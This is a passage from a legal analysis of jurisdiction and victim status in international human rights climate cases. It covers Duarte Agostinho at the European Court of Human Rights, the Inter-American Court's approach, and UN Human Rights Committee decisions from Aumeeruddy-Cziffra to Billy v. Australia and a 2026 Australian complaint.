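The applicants argued that a state adds to global warming when it permits emissions on its territory, exports fossil fuels or imports goods whose production causes emissions. They also blamed states for letting companies extract or finance fossil fuels overseas. They wanted every state to limit its emissions enough to keep warming to 1.5°C, since Portugal could not protect them alone.

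### The ordinary grounds of jurisdiction

Judges decide whether a state has jurisdiction before they ask whether it has done anything wrong. They presume that a state has jurisdiction throughout its own territory, so nobody disputed that Portugal had jurisdiction over the people who lived there. Jurisdiction over people elsewhere is exceptional, and the European Court of Human Rights found that none of the usual grounds for it applied.

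| Ground | When it arises | The six applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Control over territory | A state effectively controls an area abroad, usually after military action | No other state controlled any part of Portugal |
| Control over a person | State agents detain someone abroad, or beat or shoot someone nearby | No foreign agent had power over them |
| Link to a death abroad | A state opens its own investigation into the death, or special features connect it with the case | They were not complaining about a failure to investigate |

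The applicants accepted that their case fitted none of the established categories. They relied instead on two phrases from earlier cases, "exceptional circumstances" and "special features". The first came from *M.N. and Others v. Belgium*, which concerned people who had applied for Belgian visas from abroad. The Court replied that it had found no jurisdiction in that case and that the phrase did not create a separate test. Judges still had to ask whether the state exercised authority or control over the applicant.

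The other phrase came from *H.F. and Others v. France*, about French women and children in Kurdish-run camps in Syria. The Court accepted jurisdiction over their complaint about the right to enter one's own country, because they were French, their lives were in danger, and they could not reach any border without French help. But it refused jurisdiction over their ill-treatment in the camps, even assuming that only France could help them. So before the climate case, the Court had held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad just because it can help them.

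### Control over Convention interests

The applicants proposed a new ground for jurisdiction, which they called control over their "Convention interests". A government that regulates power stations and traffic affects whether people in other countries can live safely in their homes. The applicants argued that it therefore controls those people's interests in life, health and home, even though it doesn't physically control the people themselves. They added that governments had foreseen the effects of emissions for decades, that the effects would last, and that the emissions came from places the governments controlled. They suggested limiting the new ground to people inside the territory covered by the Convention.

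The judges conceded that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions have "a certain causal relationship" with harm to people abroad, and that climate change is an existential problem for humanity. They also acknowledged that the people harmed abroad are outside the democratic process of the state responsible. A Portuguese teenager, for example, cannot vote out the German government. This matters because, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court had given the democratic legitimacy of national authorities as a reason for judicial restraint.

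Even so, the Court refused to create a new ground. It said that a duty, however important, cannot bring someone within a state's jurisdiction, because the state owes the duty only to people who are already within it. Nor did the applicants' European Union citizenship connect them with the other member states. The main reasons are in paragraphs 205 to 213:

- **Control over the person.** Apart from cases in which state agents deliberately kill someone, jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person and not just over the person's interests.
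- **Unlimited reach.** Almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could complain about any Convention state. It would be artificial to exclude people outside Europe, given how climate change works.
- **Diffuse causes.** Emissions come from so many everyday activities, and do harm so indirectly, that it is hard to say how much one state has contributed to harm in another.
- **Uncertainty for states.** Almost any decision about those activities could make a state answerable to strangers abroad. The Convention would become a "global climate-change treaty".
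- **Other international law.** Environmental treaties tell states not to damage each other's territory, but they mainly govern relations between states and do not place the people harmed within the polluting state's jurisdiction. The Court also declined to follow human rights bodies that understand jurisdiction differently.

The worry about unlimited reach is the strongest of these. If control over a person's interests is enough to establish jurisdiction, it is hard to explain why a student in Lisbon could sue Norway but a farmer in Bangladesh could not. The worry about uncertainty is less convincing. Since *KlimaSeniorinnen*, each state owes its own residents a duty to cut emissions, and those cuts protect people everywhere. Allowing foreign applicants would greatly increase the number of people who could demand cuts, and they might argue for larger ones, but they would not be asking for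 a different kind of policy.

Armando Rocha suggests in *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the judges may have feared opening the Court to almost eight billion potential applicants. They may also have worried about the consequences for cases on armed force and cyber-activities. The Court mentioned neither, but if a test based on effects covered carbon dioxide emissions, it could hardly exclude aerial bombing.

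Some lawyers never doubted the outcome, and Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, had called the applicants "bound to fail". Corina Heri replies in Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* that the result was predictable but not inevitable. The Court normally leaves hopeless cases to a single judge or a committee, and it had already disposed of three other climate cases that way. Heri thinks it might have admitted this one and found a procedure for managing the cases that followed, as it has with other large groups of similar complaints.

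### The gap that remains

The applicants warned that the lack of a new ground for jurisdiction would leave a vacuum in the protection of rights. The Court disagreed, because each state remains responsible for its own share of the problem whatever other states do. People in Germany, for example, can complain about German emissions. Heri adds that residents can also challenge some emissions released abroad. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court was willing to consider emissions from the production of goods that Switzerland imports.

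This works fairly well for greenhouse gases, which harm people both in the country that emits them and elsewhere. But it depends on somebody in each country being able to sue. Individuals have so far failed the high-intensity exposure test, and an association must act for people affected in the country it complains about. A Portuguese applicant therefore has to rely on a German association to challenge German policy, and that association will present the harm done in Germany. People outside Europe, some of whom face much worse harm, have no case of their own in Strasbourg.

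The gap would be wider for a danger that fell mainly on foreigners. Suppose a state puts a hazardous plant on its border, where the wind usually carries any leak into the neighbouring country. The people at risk would live outside the state's territory, and few of its own residents would have reason to complain. The Court expressly left open how it would treat "more localised transboundary environmental harm". Several of its reasons in Duarte Agostinho would not apply to the plant, which has a known location and a limited number of neighbours. But the neighbours would still have to overcome the Court's general principle that jurisdiction requires control over the person.

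Ibrahim (2024), in *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*, objects that judges have applied the existing tests for jurisdiction mainly to military action overseas. Those tests suit a case in which a soldier holds a prisoner in another country, but not one in which a government allows something harmful to spread from its own territory across the border.

Rocha sees some scope for foreigners to sue in national courts. He reads the decision to mean that a state may still owe people abroad a duty under the Convention, even though they cannot enforce it in Strasbourg. This is hard to reconcile with Article 1, under which states owe the Convention rights only to people within their jurisdiction, and Rocha himself describes jurisdiction as defining that group. A foreigner might do better to rely on national law, if it allows the claim.

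Suing in a state's courts could also bring a person within that state's jurisdiction, to a limited extent. When relatives of people killed in NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia sued in Italy, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had to give them a fair hearing. But a man in Pakistan who challenged a British decision in a British court did not thereby bring the dangers he faced in Pakistan within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction. The Court did not have to consider how far this kind of jurisdiction might extend in a climate case, because the six applicants in Duarte Agostinho had not sued in any national court.

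### Nothing tried in the Portuguese courts

Once the other states were out of the case, the applicants had to show that they had exhausted their remedies in Portugal or had a good excuse for not doing so. They argued that no Portuguese court had ever decided a climate case and that the constitution protected the environment only in general terms. They said that they were young, that suing in 33 countries would have been impossibly expensive, and that emissions had to fall quickly. They also thought the Strasbourg Court should give guidance first, because every state faced the same new question.

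A government that argues an applicant failed to exhaust domestic remedies must first show that an effective remedy existed in practice as well as in theory. The applicant must then show that the remedy was inadequate or that special circumstances excused her from using it. Portugal could point to many remedies. Its constitution contains a right to a healthy environment that courts can enforce directly. Anyone may bring an *actio popularis* to protect the environment. People can also ask a civil court to prevent a threat to them, ask an administrative court to order the authorities to act, or sue the state for compensation.

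The European Court of Human Rights held that the applicants should have tried the remedies available in Portugal first. Doubts about whether a remedy will succeed don't excuse applicants from trying it, unless it is obviously futile, and Portuguese courts were already hearing other environmental cases. Legal aid was available to people without money. The burden of suing in 33 countries no longer mattered because Portugal was the only country left in the case.

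The judges also relied on Portugal's climate law, which dates from December 2021, more than a year after the six applied to Strasbourg. This was unfair to the applicants, but it probably made no difference, because the law on the *actio popularis* dates from 1995.

The Court's answer to the applicants' point about urgency was weaker. It noted that Portuguese law offers a remedy when proceedings take too long, but that remedy is compensation, which does not make up for lost time. The Portuguese government replied more convincingly that the administrative courts could grant interim measures and urgent relief. In any case, going straight to Strasbourg saved the applicants no time, since they waited three years and seven months for a decision that left them having to start over.

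The Court also defended the rule on the practical grounds that it is not equipped to establish the basic facts in large numbers of cases and that a national court should examine the evidence and the law first. These are good reasons for the rule when a danger is new and technically complicated. The ruling implies that applicants must sue at home first, however new or large the danger. Oddly, although Strasbourg does not accept an *actio popularis*, residents of a country that allows one have another remedy to try before they can apply to the Court.

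The exhaustion rule has limits. In the case about toxic waste near Naples, the Court rejected Italy's objection that residents had not used their national remedies. A claimant in a country whose courts clearly cannot order the authorities to reduce a danger would have a better excuse for not going to those courts first than the Portuguese applicants had.

The Court left open whether the six applicants were victims, because their complaint was inadmissible on other grounds. The applicants had argued that they were already victims and were also potential victims of more serious harm, while Türkiye called their complaint an *actio popularis*. The Court found too little clear information about each applicant to apply the test from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which it attributed partly to the lack of national proceedings to examine each person's situation. *Duarte Agostinho* therefore does not support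 the view that young people, or people who live near forest fires, cannot be victims.

### Two repetitions and a withdrawal

In May 2025 a committee of three judges at the European Court of Human Rights applied the ruling on jurisdiction to Daniela Uricchio and Elena De Conto, two young Italians who had sued most European states. In *De Conto v. Italy and 32 Others* (2025) and the parallel Uricchio decision, the committee found that only Italy had control over the applicants or the places where they lived, and that no special features justified extending jurisdiction to the other states. Both women had complained that they could not afford to sue in so many countries, but the committee dismissed this without discussing it.

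These decisions show that the Court treats the point as settled, but they do little to strengthen the reasoning. The two women had applied three years before the Grand Chamber ruled, and neither had made a specific argument about jurisdiction over people abroad.

The Court has been just as strict outside climate cases. In June 2025 it announced its ruling in a case about a rubber dinghy that had left Libya with about 150 people on board (European Court of Human Rights, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy*, 2025). The applicants said the rescue centre in Rome had put them in danger by letting a Libyan ship take over the rescue. The Court found that Italy had no jurisdiction over the applicants.

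Another climate case against many states ended without a ruling on jurisdiction. In June 2022, five people living in France, Greece, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland filed complaints against those countries and seven others. They argued that the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy, including fossil fuels, prevented governments from acting quickly on climate change. The Court postponed the case until it had decided the three Grand Chamber cases.

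In July 2024, three months after *Duarte Agostinho*, the applicants in *Soubeste* withdrew their complaint. The European Court of Human Rights' *Maya Soubeste against Austria and 11 others* (2024) records that they did so because most of the twelve states had left the Energy Charter Treaty or announced that they would. The Court struck the case out that November. Dupré (2024), in *Withdrawal of the complaint on the Energy Charter Treaty at the ECHR*, says that the complaint helped persuade states to leave by drawing attention to the treaty. It was part of a wider campaign, so its effect is hard to measure. If the applicants had continued, each would almost certainly have lost against every state except the one where they lived.

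### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, takes a different view of cross-border harm. It set out this view in 2017 in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, after Colombia asked about states' duties to protect the Caribbean marine environment. Colombia suggested that a regional treaty against pollution might give each member state jurisdiction throughout the area the treaty covered. The Court rejected that idea but accepted another basis for jurisdiction.

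Under the advisory opinion, a person harmed by cross-border pollution is within the jurisdiction of the state where the pollution began if there is a causal link between what happened there and the violation of that person's rights. That state has jurisdiction because it controls the activity and can prevent the harm. It is responsible only for significant damage, and the judges said that jurisdiction over people abroad must remain exceptional. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar approach in *Sacchi v. Argentina*.

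The wording of the two conventions does not explain the difference. The American Convention protects people "subject to" a state's jurisdiction, and the European Convention protects people "within" it. The drafters of both removed a reference to territory from an earlier version. The Inter-American Court took this change as a sign that protection extends beyond a state's borders. The European Court of Human Rights thinks the European drafting history supports a mainly territorial rule, because the drafters made the change to include people who were in a country without officially residing there.

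The Inter-American test places responsibility on the government that can stop the harm, which the government of the victims' own country may be unable to do. It also prevents a state from escaping responsibility by putting a danger where only foreigners will suffer from it. It seems the better rule for a dam, a chemical works or a reactor near a border, and the need to prove a causal link keeps the number of claimants reasonable.

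For greenhouse gases, that requirement may exclude hardly anyone, because every state contributes to warming and everyone feels some of its effects. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion issued a year after *Duarte Agostinho*, repeated the test and added that damage to the climate is by definition transboundary. A strict view of causation could still limit how many claims succeed, but judges would then have to examine difficult scientific evidence just to decide whether they could hear the case. The Strasbourg rule is much easier to apply at that stage, but it excludes the foreign neighbours of a single dangerous plant along with everyone harmed by the world's emissions.

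The Inter-American judges were also answering general questions from governments. They did not have to deal with thousands of individual complaints, so the advisory opinions do not show how the test would work if a court faced that many.

It is also not entirely clear how the test applies before any harm occurs. The main formula refers to damage that has already crossed a border, and the 2025 opinion repeats it in that form. But under paragraph 102 of the 2017 opinion, "potential victims" of an activity are also within the jurisdiction of the state where it takes place. Someone who lives across the border from a dangerous facility could rely on that sentence before any accident, though she would still have to show that the facility put her own rights at risk.

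## The UN Human Rights Committee and threats that have not yet materialised

The Human Rights Committee accepts complaints about future harm only if the harm to the person complaining is imminent. It developed this imminence test in cases about immigration law, nuclear weapons and genetically modified maize, and has since applied it to people whose islands are flooding. By March 2026, 116 states had accepted the Committee's power to hear individual complaints (UN Geneva, 2026), more than twice the number under the Strasbourg Court's jurisdiction.

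### Twenty women in Mauritius

Until 1977, anyone who married a Mauritian could live in Mauritius. New laws that year kept this right for foreign wives but took it away from foreign husbands. A husband now had to ask a minister for a residence permit, which the minister could refuse or cancel. The minister could also deport him, and no court could review the decision. Twenty Mauritian women complained to the Committee. Three of them had foreign husbands and seventeen were unmarried.

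The Committee decided the case in April 1981, and the UN published it as *Shirin Aumeeruddy-Cziffra and 19 other Mauritian women v. Mauritius* (1984). Later cases rely on the rule in paragraph 9.2. A victim must be "actually affected", although how strictly this requirement applies is "a matter of degree". Nobody can challenge a law in the abstract through an *actio popularis*. If the state has not yet applied the law to the complainant's detriment, her risk of being affected must be "more than a theoretical possibility".

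The three married women were victims even though the government had not formally refused any of their husbands a permit or ordered him to leave. They did not know how long they could keep living with their husbands in their own country. Aumeeruddy-Cziffra, an opposition politician, had waited more than three years for a decision on her husband's permit. If the minister refused it, she would have to give up either her political career or life with her husband. The Committee regarded this insecurity as an existing interference and found that Mauritius had discriminated against the women because of their sex.

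The Committee found that the seventeen unmarried women were not victims, because the laws did not interfere with any family life they had and there was no evidence that any of them personally faced a risk of such interference. The possibility that one of them might later marry a foreigner was not enough.

The women who had only a future risk to rely on lost, although "more than a theoretical possibility" sounds like an easy test to pass. The married women hardly needed that test, because the laws were already disrupting their lives, much as the Victorian statutes in Belfast disrupted Jeffrey Dudgeon's.

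### Radioactive waste in Port Hope

Between 1945 and 1952, a Canadian state-owned company, Eldorado Nuclear, dumped radioactive waste in Port Hope, Ontario, a town of 10,000 people. Residents unknowingly used some of it as building material, and the contamination of their homes became known in 1975. The authorities cleared about 400 places, but about 200,000 tons of waste remained in the town at eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

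The chair of a local environmental group complained in April 1980 on behalf of herself, 129 residents who had authorised her, and the town's present and future generations. She said that radiation in the town exceeded the safety levels approved by Canada's nuclear regulator and threatened lives because it causes cancer and genetic defects.

In *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982), reprinted by Robb in *International Environmental Law Reports*, the Committee accepted that the complainant had standing for herself and for the residents who had specifically authorised her. It left open whether anyone could complain on behalf of future generations. The Committee agreed that the case raised "serious issues" about the duty to protect life, but declared it inadmissible because she had not tried the Canadian courts. She had argued that a lawsuit would fail because injuries from low-level radiation take so long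 to appear that they are very hard to prove.

The decision gives some support to people who live beside a physical hazard, since the complainants did not have to prove that anyone was ill. That support is limited because the Committee had no imminence test yet. On standing, Canada had also objected only to the claim for future generations and had not disputed that the living residents were victims, so the case does not show how the Committee would have answered a government that contested their status.

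### Cruise missiles at Woensdrecht

In June 1984, the Dutch government agreed to accept 48 American nuclear cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht if arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed. Construction at the base began in April 1986 and ended in November 1987. The next month the two powers signed a treaty that cancelled the plan, and the missiles never arrived.

In November 1990, 6,588 Dutch citizens complained that the preparations had violated their right to life by making the base a target for a Soviet attack. They also objected to other nuclear weapons already in the country. The government replied that the complaint was an *actio popularis*, because every citizen has an interest in not suffering an enemy's response. The complainants' lawyer answered that on this view the Covenant would be useless against large-scale violations.

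In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the Committee agreed with the lawyer that any number of people may complain together as long as each is a victim, and that their numbers alone do not turn the case into an *actio popularis*. Letsas later made a similar argument against the Strasbourg Court.

The 6,588 complainants still lost, because the Committee did not accept that any of them was a victim. Under the imminence test in paragraph 6.4, a complainant must show that an act or omission of the state has already adversely affected her enjoyment of a right, or that such an effect is imminent, for example because of an existing law, official decision or established practice. The violation must also be "specific to each of them". The Committee found that neither the preparations nor the weapons already in the country met this test.

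The Committee gave almost no reasons. It did not say whether an attack on Woensdrecht was too unlikely, too distant in time or too general a danger. The complainants had relied on *Soering*, in which the Strasbourg Court had accepted a real risk of future ill-treatment. But Soering would have faced that risk as soon as Britain extradited him, whereas the Dutch complainants would have come to harm only if a war had broken out and the enemy had attacked.

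The requirement that the threat be specific to each person seems to conflict with the ruling that large numbers are no obstacle. If "specific" means that the danger must distinguish the complainant from other people, a threat to a whole country can never qualify. If it means that she must face the danger herself, thousands of people can each meet the requirement. The second reading fits the decision better, because the ruling on numbers would have had little point under the first.

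The Committee did share one of the Strasbourg Court's concerns, remarking that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about policies such as disarmament. A danger to a whole country nearly always involves such a policy, so the remark could count against many complaints even if the number of people affected is no obstacle.

### Nuclear tests and a disputed catastrophe

Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, residents of Papeete in French Polynesia, complained to the Committee in July 1995 about the same French nuclear tests as the applicants in *Tauira*. Noël Narii Tauira had at first joined their complaint but withdrew to go to Strasbourg instead. The Committee twice declined to ask France to refrain from testing while it considered the complaint, and France carried out six underground tests.

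The two residents feared that radiation would leak from the test shafts and reach people through the fish they ate. Their lawyer pointed to reports of radioactive iodine and caesium in the lagoon at Mururoa, one of the test sites. She conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, since cancers can take 10 to 30 years to develop. France replied that several independent missions had visited the area and that the level of radioactive caesium in French Polynesia was a third of the level in France itself.

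In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Committee held that neither complainant was a victim. It also changed the wording of the test. Paragraph 5.4 requires a "real threat" of harm and cites the cruise missile case, although that case required an imminent effect. Paragraph 5.5 then uses both "imminent threat" and "real threat", apparently as synonyms.

The two wordings differ, at least for a danger like this one. A person who swallows radioactive material today faces a real threat of cancer, but the cancer may be twenty years away. If "real threat" had become the settled test, people with good enough evidence could have complained about harm that takes a long time to develop. The Committee did not discuss the difference, and it would probably have rejected this complaint under either wording because it found the evidence insufficient.

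The residents also argued that further tests would widen cracks in the atolls and make an accident "of catastrophic proportions" more likely. The Committee answered in paragraph 5.6 that this claim was highly controversial even among the scientists concerned and that it could not determine whether the claim was correct.

The Committee declined to assess how large the risk was because scientists disagreed about it, and the residents lost because they had to prove that they were victims. A practical argument for this approach is that the Committee works from written submissions and has no geologists of its own, so it is badly placed to settle a scientific dispute. But experts are most likely to disagree about catastrophes that have never happened, and a government that controls a test site can limit the evidence that might settle the matter.

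The residents' lawyer had suggested that the Committee admit the complaint if the two had made out an arguable case, and weigh the evidence about the danger when it reached the merits. The Committee would still have lacked geological expertise, but France would have had to defend its safety measures in full written proceedings. Instead, the Committee found the complaint inadmissible, even though the two lived in the region where France was testing nuclear weapons. It ended its reasoning by repeating its 1984 statement that testing, possessing and deploying such weapons are among the gravest dangers to human life.

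### Grave dangers and new technology in 2006

Ten years later, a group of 2,084 Dutch citizens complained to the Committee that their government was putting their lives at risk by holding that nuclear weapons could be lawful. They had gone to court in the Netherlands to have various uses of nuclear weapons declared illegal, but the Dutch Supreme Court had dismissed their case in December 2001, partly because it saw no realistic threat that anyone would use such weapons. The citizens told the Committee that imminence means something "of a completely different order" when the danger is nuclear war.

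The government replied that it had no plans to use nuclear weapons and had worked for disarmament. It added that people who really thought an attack was imminent would not have waited years after the Supreme Court's ruling before complaining.

In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the Committee again relied on the word "imminent" and declared the complaint inadmissible. It did not respond to the argument about nuclear war. The decision therefore suggests that a complainant must show the same degree of imminence however severe the threat is.

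Requiring a threat to be imminent is hard to defend for the gravest dangers. The Committee gives a state six months to reply to a complaint, while a nuclear crisis can begin and end within days. By the time such a threat is imminent in the ordinary sense, the procedure is too slow to help anyone. A better test might be whether the last realistic opportunity to prevent the harm is close. Even under that test, these complainants would have struggled, because they were objecting to a legal opinion about weapons that the government said it did not intend to use.

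André Brun's complaint concerned genetically modified crops, whose dangers were uncertain. In April 2000 the French agriculture minister authorised a company, Biogemma, to grow such crops in an open field. In August 2001 Brun and about 200 other people destroyed a plot of modified maize at Cléon d'Andran, in south-eastern France. The courts convicted him, and on appeal he received a two-month suspended prison sentence and a 300-euro fine.

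Brun told the Committee that he had acted out of necessity. He relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a state should guard against serious dangers before science has confirmed them. He called himself a "potential direct victim" of the crop trials and argued that his conviction showed the lack of proper legislation had affected him personally. France answered that he had been punished for destroying other people's property and had not claimed the maize affected his own health or surroundings.

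In *André Brun v. France* (2006), the Committee applied the imminence test and found no actual or imminent violation of Brun's rights to life and private life. It did not discuss the precautionary principle. The minister's authorisation was the kind of official decision that the test mentions, but Brun could not show that it was about to harm him. An organic farmer with fields beside the trial plot might have had a better case. The Committee's decision suggests that a person cannot easily gain victim status by breaking the law to protest against a dangerous policy.

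Brun also argued that France had denied him a say in the matter, violating his right to take part in public affairs. The Committee replied that he had taken part through public debate, his elected representatives and an association.

### People on low-lying islands

Ioane Teitiota and his wife moved from Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, to New Zealand in 2007. New Zealand refused to recognise him as a refugee or protected person and deported him in September 2015. He complained that rising seas had contaminated the fresh water in Kiribati and left so little habitable land that people were fighting over it. New Zealand argued that he faced no imminent risk to his life and that his situation was the same as everyone else's in Kiribati.

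The UN Human Rights Committee adopted its decision in October 2019 and published it as *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020). It accepted that Teitiota was a victim. It explained that in deportation cases the requirement of imminence applies mainly to the decision to remove the person, and that how soon the harm would follow affects only whether the risk is real. Teitiota's deportation had been imminent when he complained. The Committee added that he described "a real predicament", not a hypothetical future harm, because he faced a lack of drinking water and work and a threat of violence.

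He lost on the merits because New Zealand's decision was not clearly arbitrary or a denial of justice, according to the summary in InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. But the fact that the whole population of Kiribati shared his predicament did not count against his victim status. Like *Soering*, the case is of limited use to people complaining about inaction, because a government that fails to control a danger usually takes no decision about a named person.

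In May 2019, eight members of an Indigenous minority in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, complained that Australia had done too little to cut emissions or protect the four small islands where they lived. Six of their children were also part of the case. None of them had a deportation order to rely on. On Boigu, the village flooded every year. Masig was losing about a metre of land a year, and a tidal surge there had destroyed family graves. The islanders expected some of the islands to become uninhabitable within about ten years.

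Australia said that the possible effects of a slow process did not make anyone a victim. The islanders replied that, if this were right, they would have to wait until they had lost their land and culture before they could complain. The Committee decided the case, *Billy v. Australia*, in July 2022, and the official text appeared as *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023). Paragraph 7.10 gives several reasons for accepting them as victims:

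- Flooding and erosion had already affected them personally.
- Their islands were small and low-lying and probably offered few safe places to move to.
- They depended on limited natural resources and on predictable weather and seasons.
- They were unlikely to be able to pay for adequate protection themselves.

The Committee concluded that the risk to the islanders' rights was "more than a theoretical possibility". It repeated the imminence test but did not say that the future harm was imminent. It was enough at this stage that Australia was a large emitter with a highly developed economy, and the islanders did not have to prove how much of the sea-level rise Australia had caused.

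In *KlimaSeniorinnen* two years later, the Strasbourg Court also considered the ability to adapt, and the Swiss women's ability to protect themselves from the heat counted against them. In *Billy*, the islanders' lack of money and space counted in their favour. The two bodies may therefore be closer than their different tests suggest, since both look for people who are highly exposed and cannot easily protect themselves. But the islanders did not have to produce medical certificates. Unlike Bordes and Temeharo, they could also point to a report by an Australian government agency that climate change threatened the islands, so the Committee did not have to settle a scientific dispute.

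### What "imminent" has meant in practice

The table compares what had already happened in each case with the wording of the test.

| Case | What had already happened | Wording for future harm | Victim status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aumeeruddy-Cziffra*, three wives | Their husbands had lost the right to live in Mauritius | "more than a theoretical possibility" | Accepted |
| *Aumeeruddy-Cziffra*, 17 unmarried women | Nothing that affected a family of theirs | "more than a theoretical possibility" | Refused |
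| *E.H.P.* | Waste lay near homes | None | Standing accepted; failed on national remedies |
| *E.W.* | The base was ready, but no cruise missiles had arrived | "imminent" | Refused |
| *Bordes* | Six tests, with disputed effects | "real threat" and "imminent threat" | Refused |
| *Aalbersberg* | The state held that using nuclear weapons could be lawful | "imminent" | Refused |
| *Brun* | A trial of modified maize | "imminent" | Refused |
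| *Teitiota* | A decision to deport him to a place short of water | "imminent" and "real risk" | Accepted |
| *Billy* | Flooding and erosion where they lived | "imminent" and "more than a theoretical possibility" | Accepted |

The outcomes follow the second column more closely than the third. Whatever words it used, the Committee accepted as victims people whose lives the problem had already disrupted or whom the state had decided to send into danger. It did not recognise anyone in these cases as a victim solely because a government had failed to prevent a harm that had not yet begun.

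*Billy* can nevertheless support a more generous reading. The islanders complained partly about losing their homes a decade later, and the Committee allowed that complaint because the process had already started. Someone in the early stages of a worsening danger can therefore argue that its worst effects need not be imminent. Verena Kahl calls the decision groundbreaking but finds the Committee's position on victim status hesitant. That seems fair, because the Committee did not need to decide whether a serious future risk would have been enough without the floods.

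On the merits, the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to private life and to their culture, but not their right to life, partly because the country could still act in the 10 to 15 years before the islands became uninhabitable. Three members objected that a reasonably foreseeable threat to life should have been enough. A person may therefore qualify as a victim under *Billy* and still lose a right-to-life claim because the danger is too far off.

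### What organisations can do

An organisation cannot complain to the Committee in its own name. Article 1 of the Optional Protocol mentions only individuals, and in the Mauritian case the Committee said it may consider only complaints about individuals who are themselves alleged to be victims. The Committee therefore has no equivalent of the rule that let the Swiss association succeed in Strasbourg.

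Organisations have still helped bring many of these cases. The chair of the Port Hope group represented 129 of her neighbours, though only because each had authorised her. A foundation called Ban the Cruise Missiles coordinated a Dutch lawsuit by some 20,000 people, including the 6,588 who later complained to the Committee. The Association of Lawyers for Peace was a party to the second Dutch lawsuit, but only individuals took that case to the Committee. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, represented the Torres Strait islanders.

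Outsiders can also ask to submit comments. In the islanders' case, the Committee accepted submissions from Martin Scheinin and from David Boyd and John Knox, who wrote jointly. It rejected two other requests because they came too late.

One advantage of this arrangement over the Strasbourg rule for associations is that a government cannot block a complaint by refusing to register an organisation, because the organisation is only helping people who could complain without it. But the organisation must find at least one person who qualifies as a victim. When a danger has not yet affected anyone, even a well-informed and representative organisation can do no more before the Committee than a private individual.

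### Ten Australians and fossil fuel exports

A complaint submitted on 20 June 2026 may show how far *Billy* extends beyond small islands. In Earthjustice's *Communication to the Human Rights Committee* (2026), Anne Poelina and nine other people argue that Australia violates their rights by failing to limit the production of coal, oil and gas for export. These exports accounted for about 80 per cent of Australia's total carbon dioxide footprint from fossil fuels in 2022. Earthjustice, an American organisation, prepared the complaint with Environmental Justice Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre, and all three act only as lawyers.

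On victim status the argument is short. The ten say that they have experienced the violations "directly and personally" and have provided enough evidence. They do not ask the Committee to relax the imminence test, and most of their evidence is about harm they have already suffered:

- Poelina, an Aboriginal elder from Western Australia, was away from her home for almost three years after record floods in 2023.
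- Jack Egan nearly died defending his house from the bushfires of 2019–2020, which destroyed it.
- Brendon Donohue, who is legally blind, spent ten days trapped in his flat by a flood, without the medication he needs to preserve his remaining sight.
- Melissa Fisher has been in hospital during heatwaves because of conditions that heat brings on.

The complaint also relies on future harm. Fisher, for example, says that worse heatwaves could leave her unable to care for herself or get to a hospital. Adding future harm to present harm is a sensible way to plead the case, given the Committee's earlier decisions. A complaint based only on forecasts would look more like *Bordes*, whereas floods, fires and hospital stays look more like the "real predicament" in *Teitiota*.

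The ten differ from the Torres Strait islanders in ways that Australia can use against them. They live in different places and complain about different events, including fires, floods, heat and a toxic algal bloom, rather than belonging to one small community that the sea is gradually surrounding. Many other Australians have been through similar disasters. After *E.W.*, their numbers should not matter, but each of the ten still has to show a threat specific to him or her. Having been through one disaster also does not prove that a person will face another. Egan can say that he worries on hot, dry days, but his strongest claim is about a past fire.

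They will also have to connect these events to Australia's conduct. They have submitted expert evidence that climate change made each event substantially more likely and more severe. In *Billy*, the Committee did not require proof of Australia's share at the admissibility stage, but the violations it later found were failures to protect the islands, such as delays in building sea walls. A complaint about coal burned in other countries cannot rely on a local failure of that kind.

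One complainant, Rikki Dank, now lives outside Australia. The complaint argues that she remains under Australia's effective control because her traditional land and cultural practices are exposed to climate change that Australia is failing to prevent. This resembles the theory of control over a person's interests that the Strasbourg Court rejected in *Duarte Agostinho*. Her simpler argument is that she suffered some of the harm while in Australia.

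A decision may take years. The Torres Strait Islanders waited more than three years for theirs, and in 2025 the Committee could not hold its autumn session because the United Nations was short of money.

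## Children and future generations as claimants

When residents of Port Hope complained about radioactive waste in 1980, the Human Rights Committee left open whether anyone could complain on behalf of the town's future generations. Lawyers have since tried similar claims in many courts, often alongside claims for living children. Koistinen (2025), in *Litigating for the Future*, found that some judges are more receptive than others and that it remains unclear who counts as a future generation. Part of the confusion is that one lawsuit may contain three different claims:

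- A living child says that she will face the danger for longer than an adult will.
- A living person speaks for people who are not yet born.
- Future people have rights of their own, which today's governments can violate.

A legal system can let a citizen sue on behalf of future generations without deciding that those generations have rights, just as it can let her sue to protect a forest. It can also recognise their rights without giving anyone the power to enforce them.

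### Sixteen children and five governments

In September 2019, sixteen children from twelve countries complained about climate change to the Committee on the Rights of the Child. This UN body monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child and hears complaints against states that have accepted its power to do so. The children made the same complaint against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. One of them was Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner. The case, *Sacchi v. Argentina*, is named after another, Chiara Sacchi from Argentina.

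According to the Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021), Argentina called the complaint generic. Sacchi had described a windstorm in her neighbourhood, power cuts during extreme heat that ruined food and disrupted her schoolwork, and hailstones the size of golf balls that hit her. Argentina replied that she had provided no evidence for any of this.

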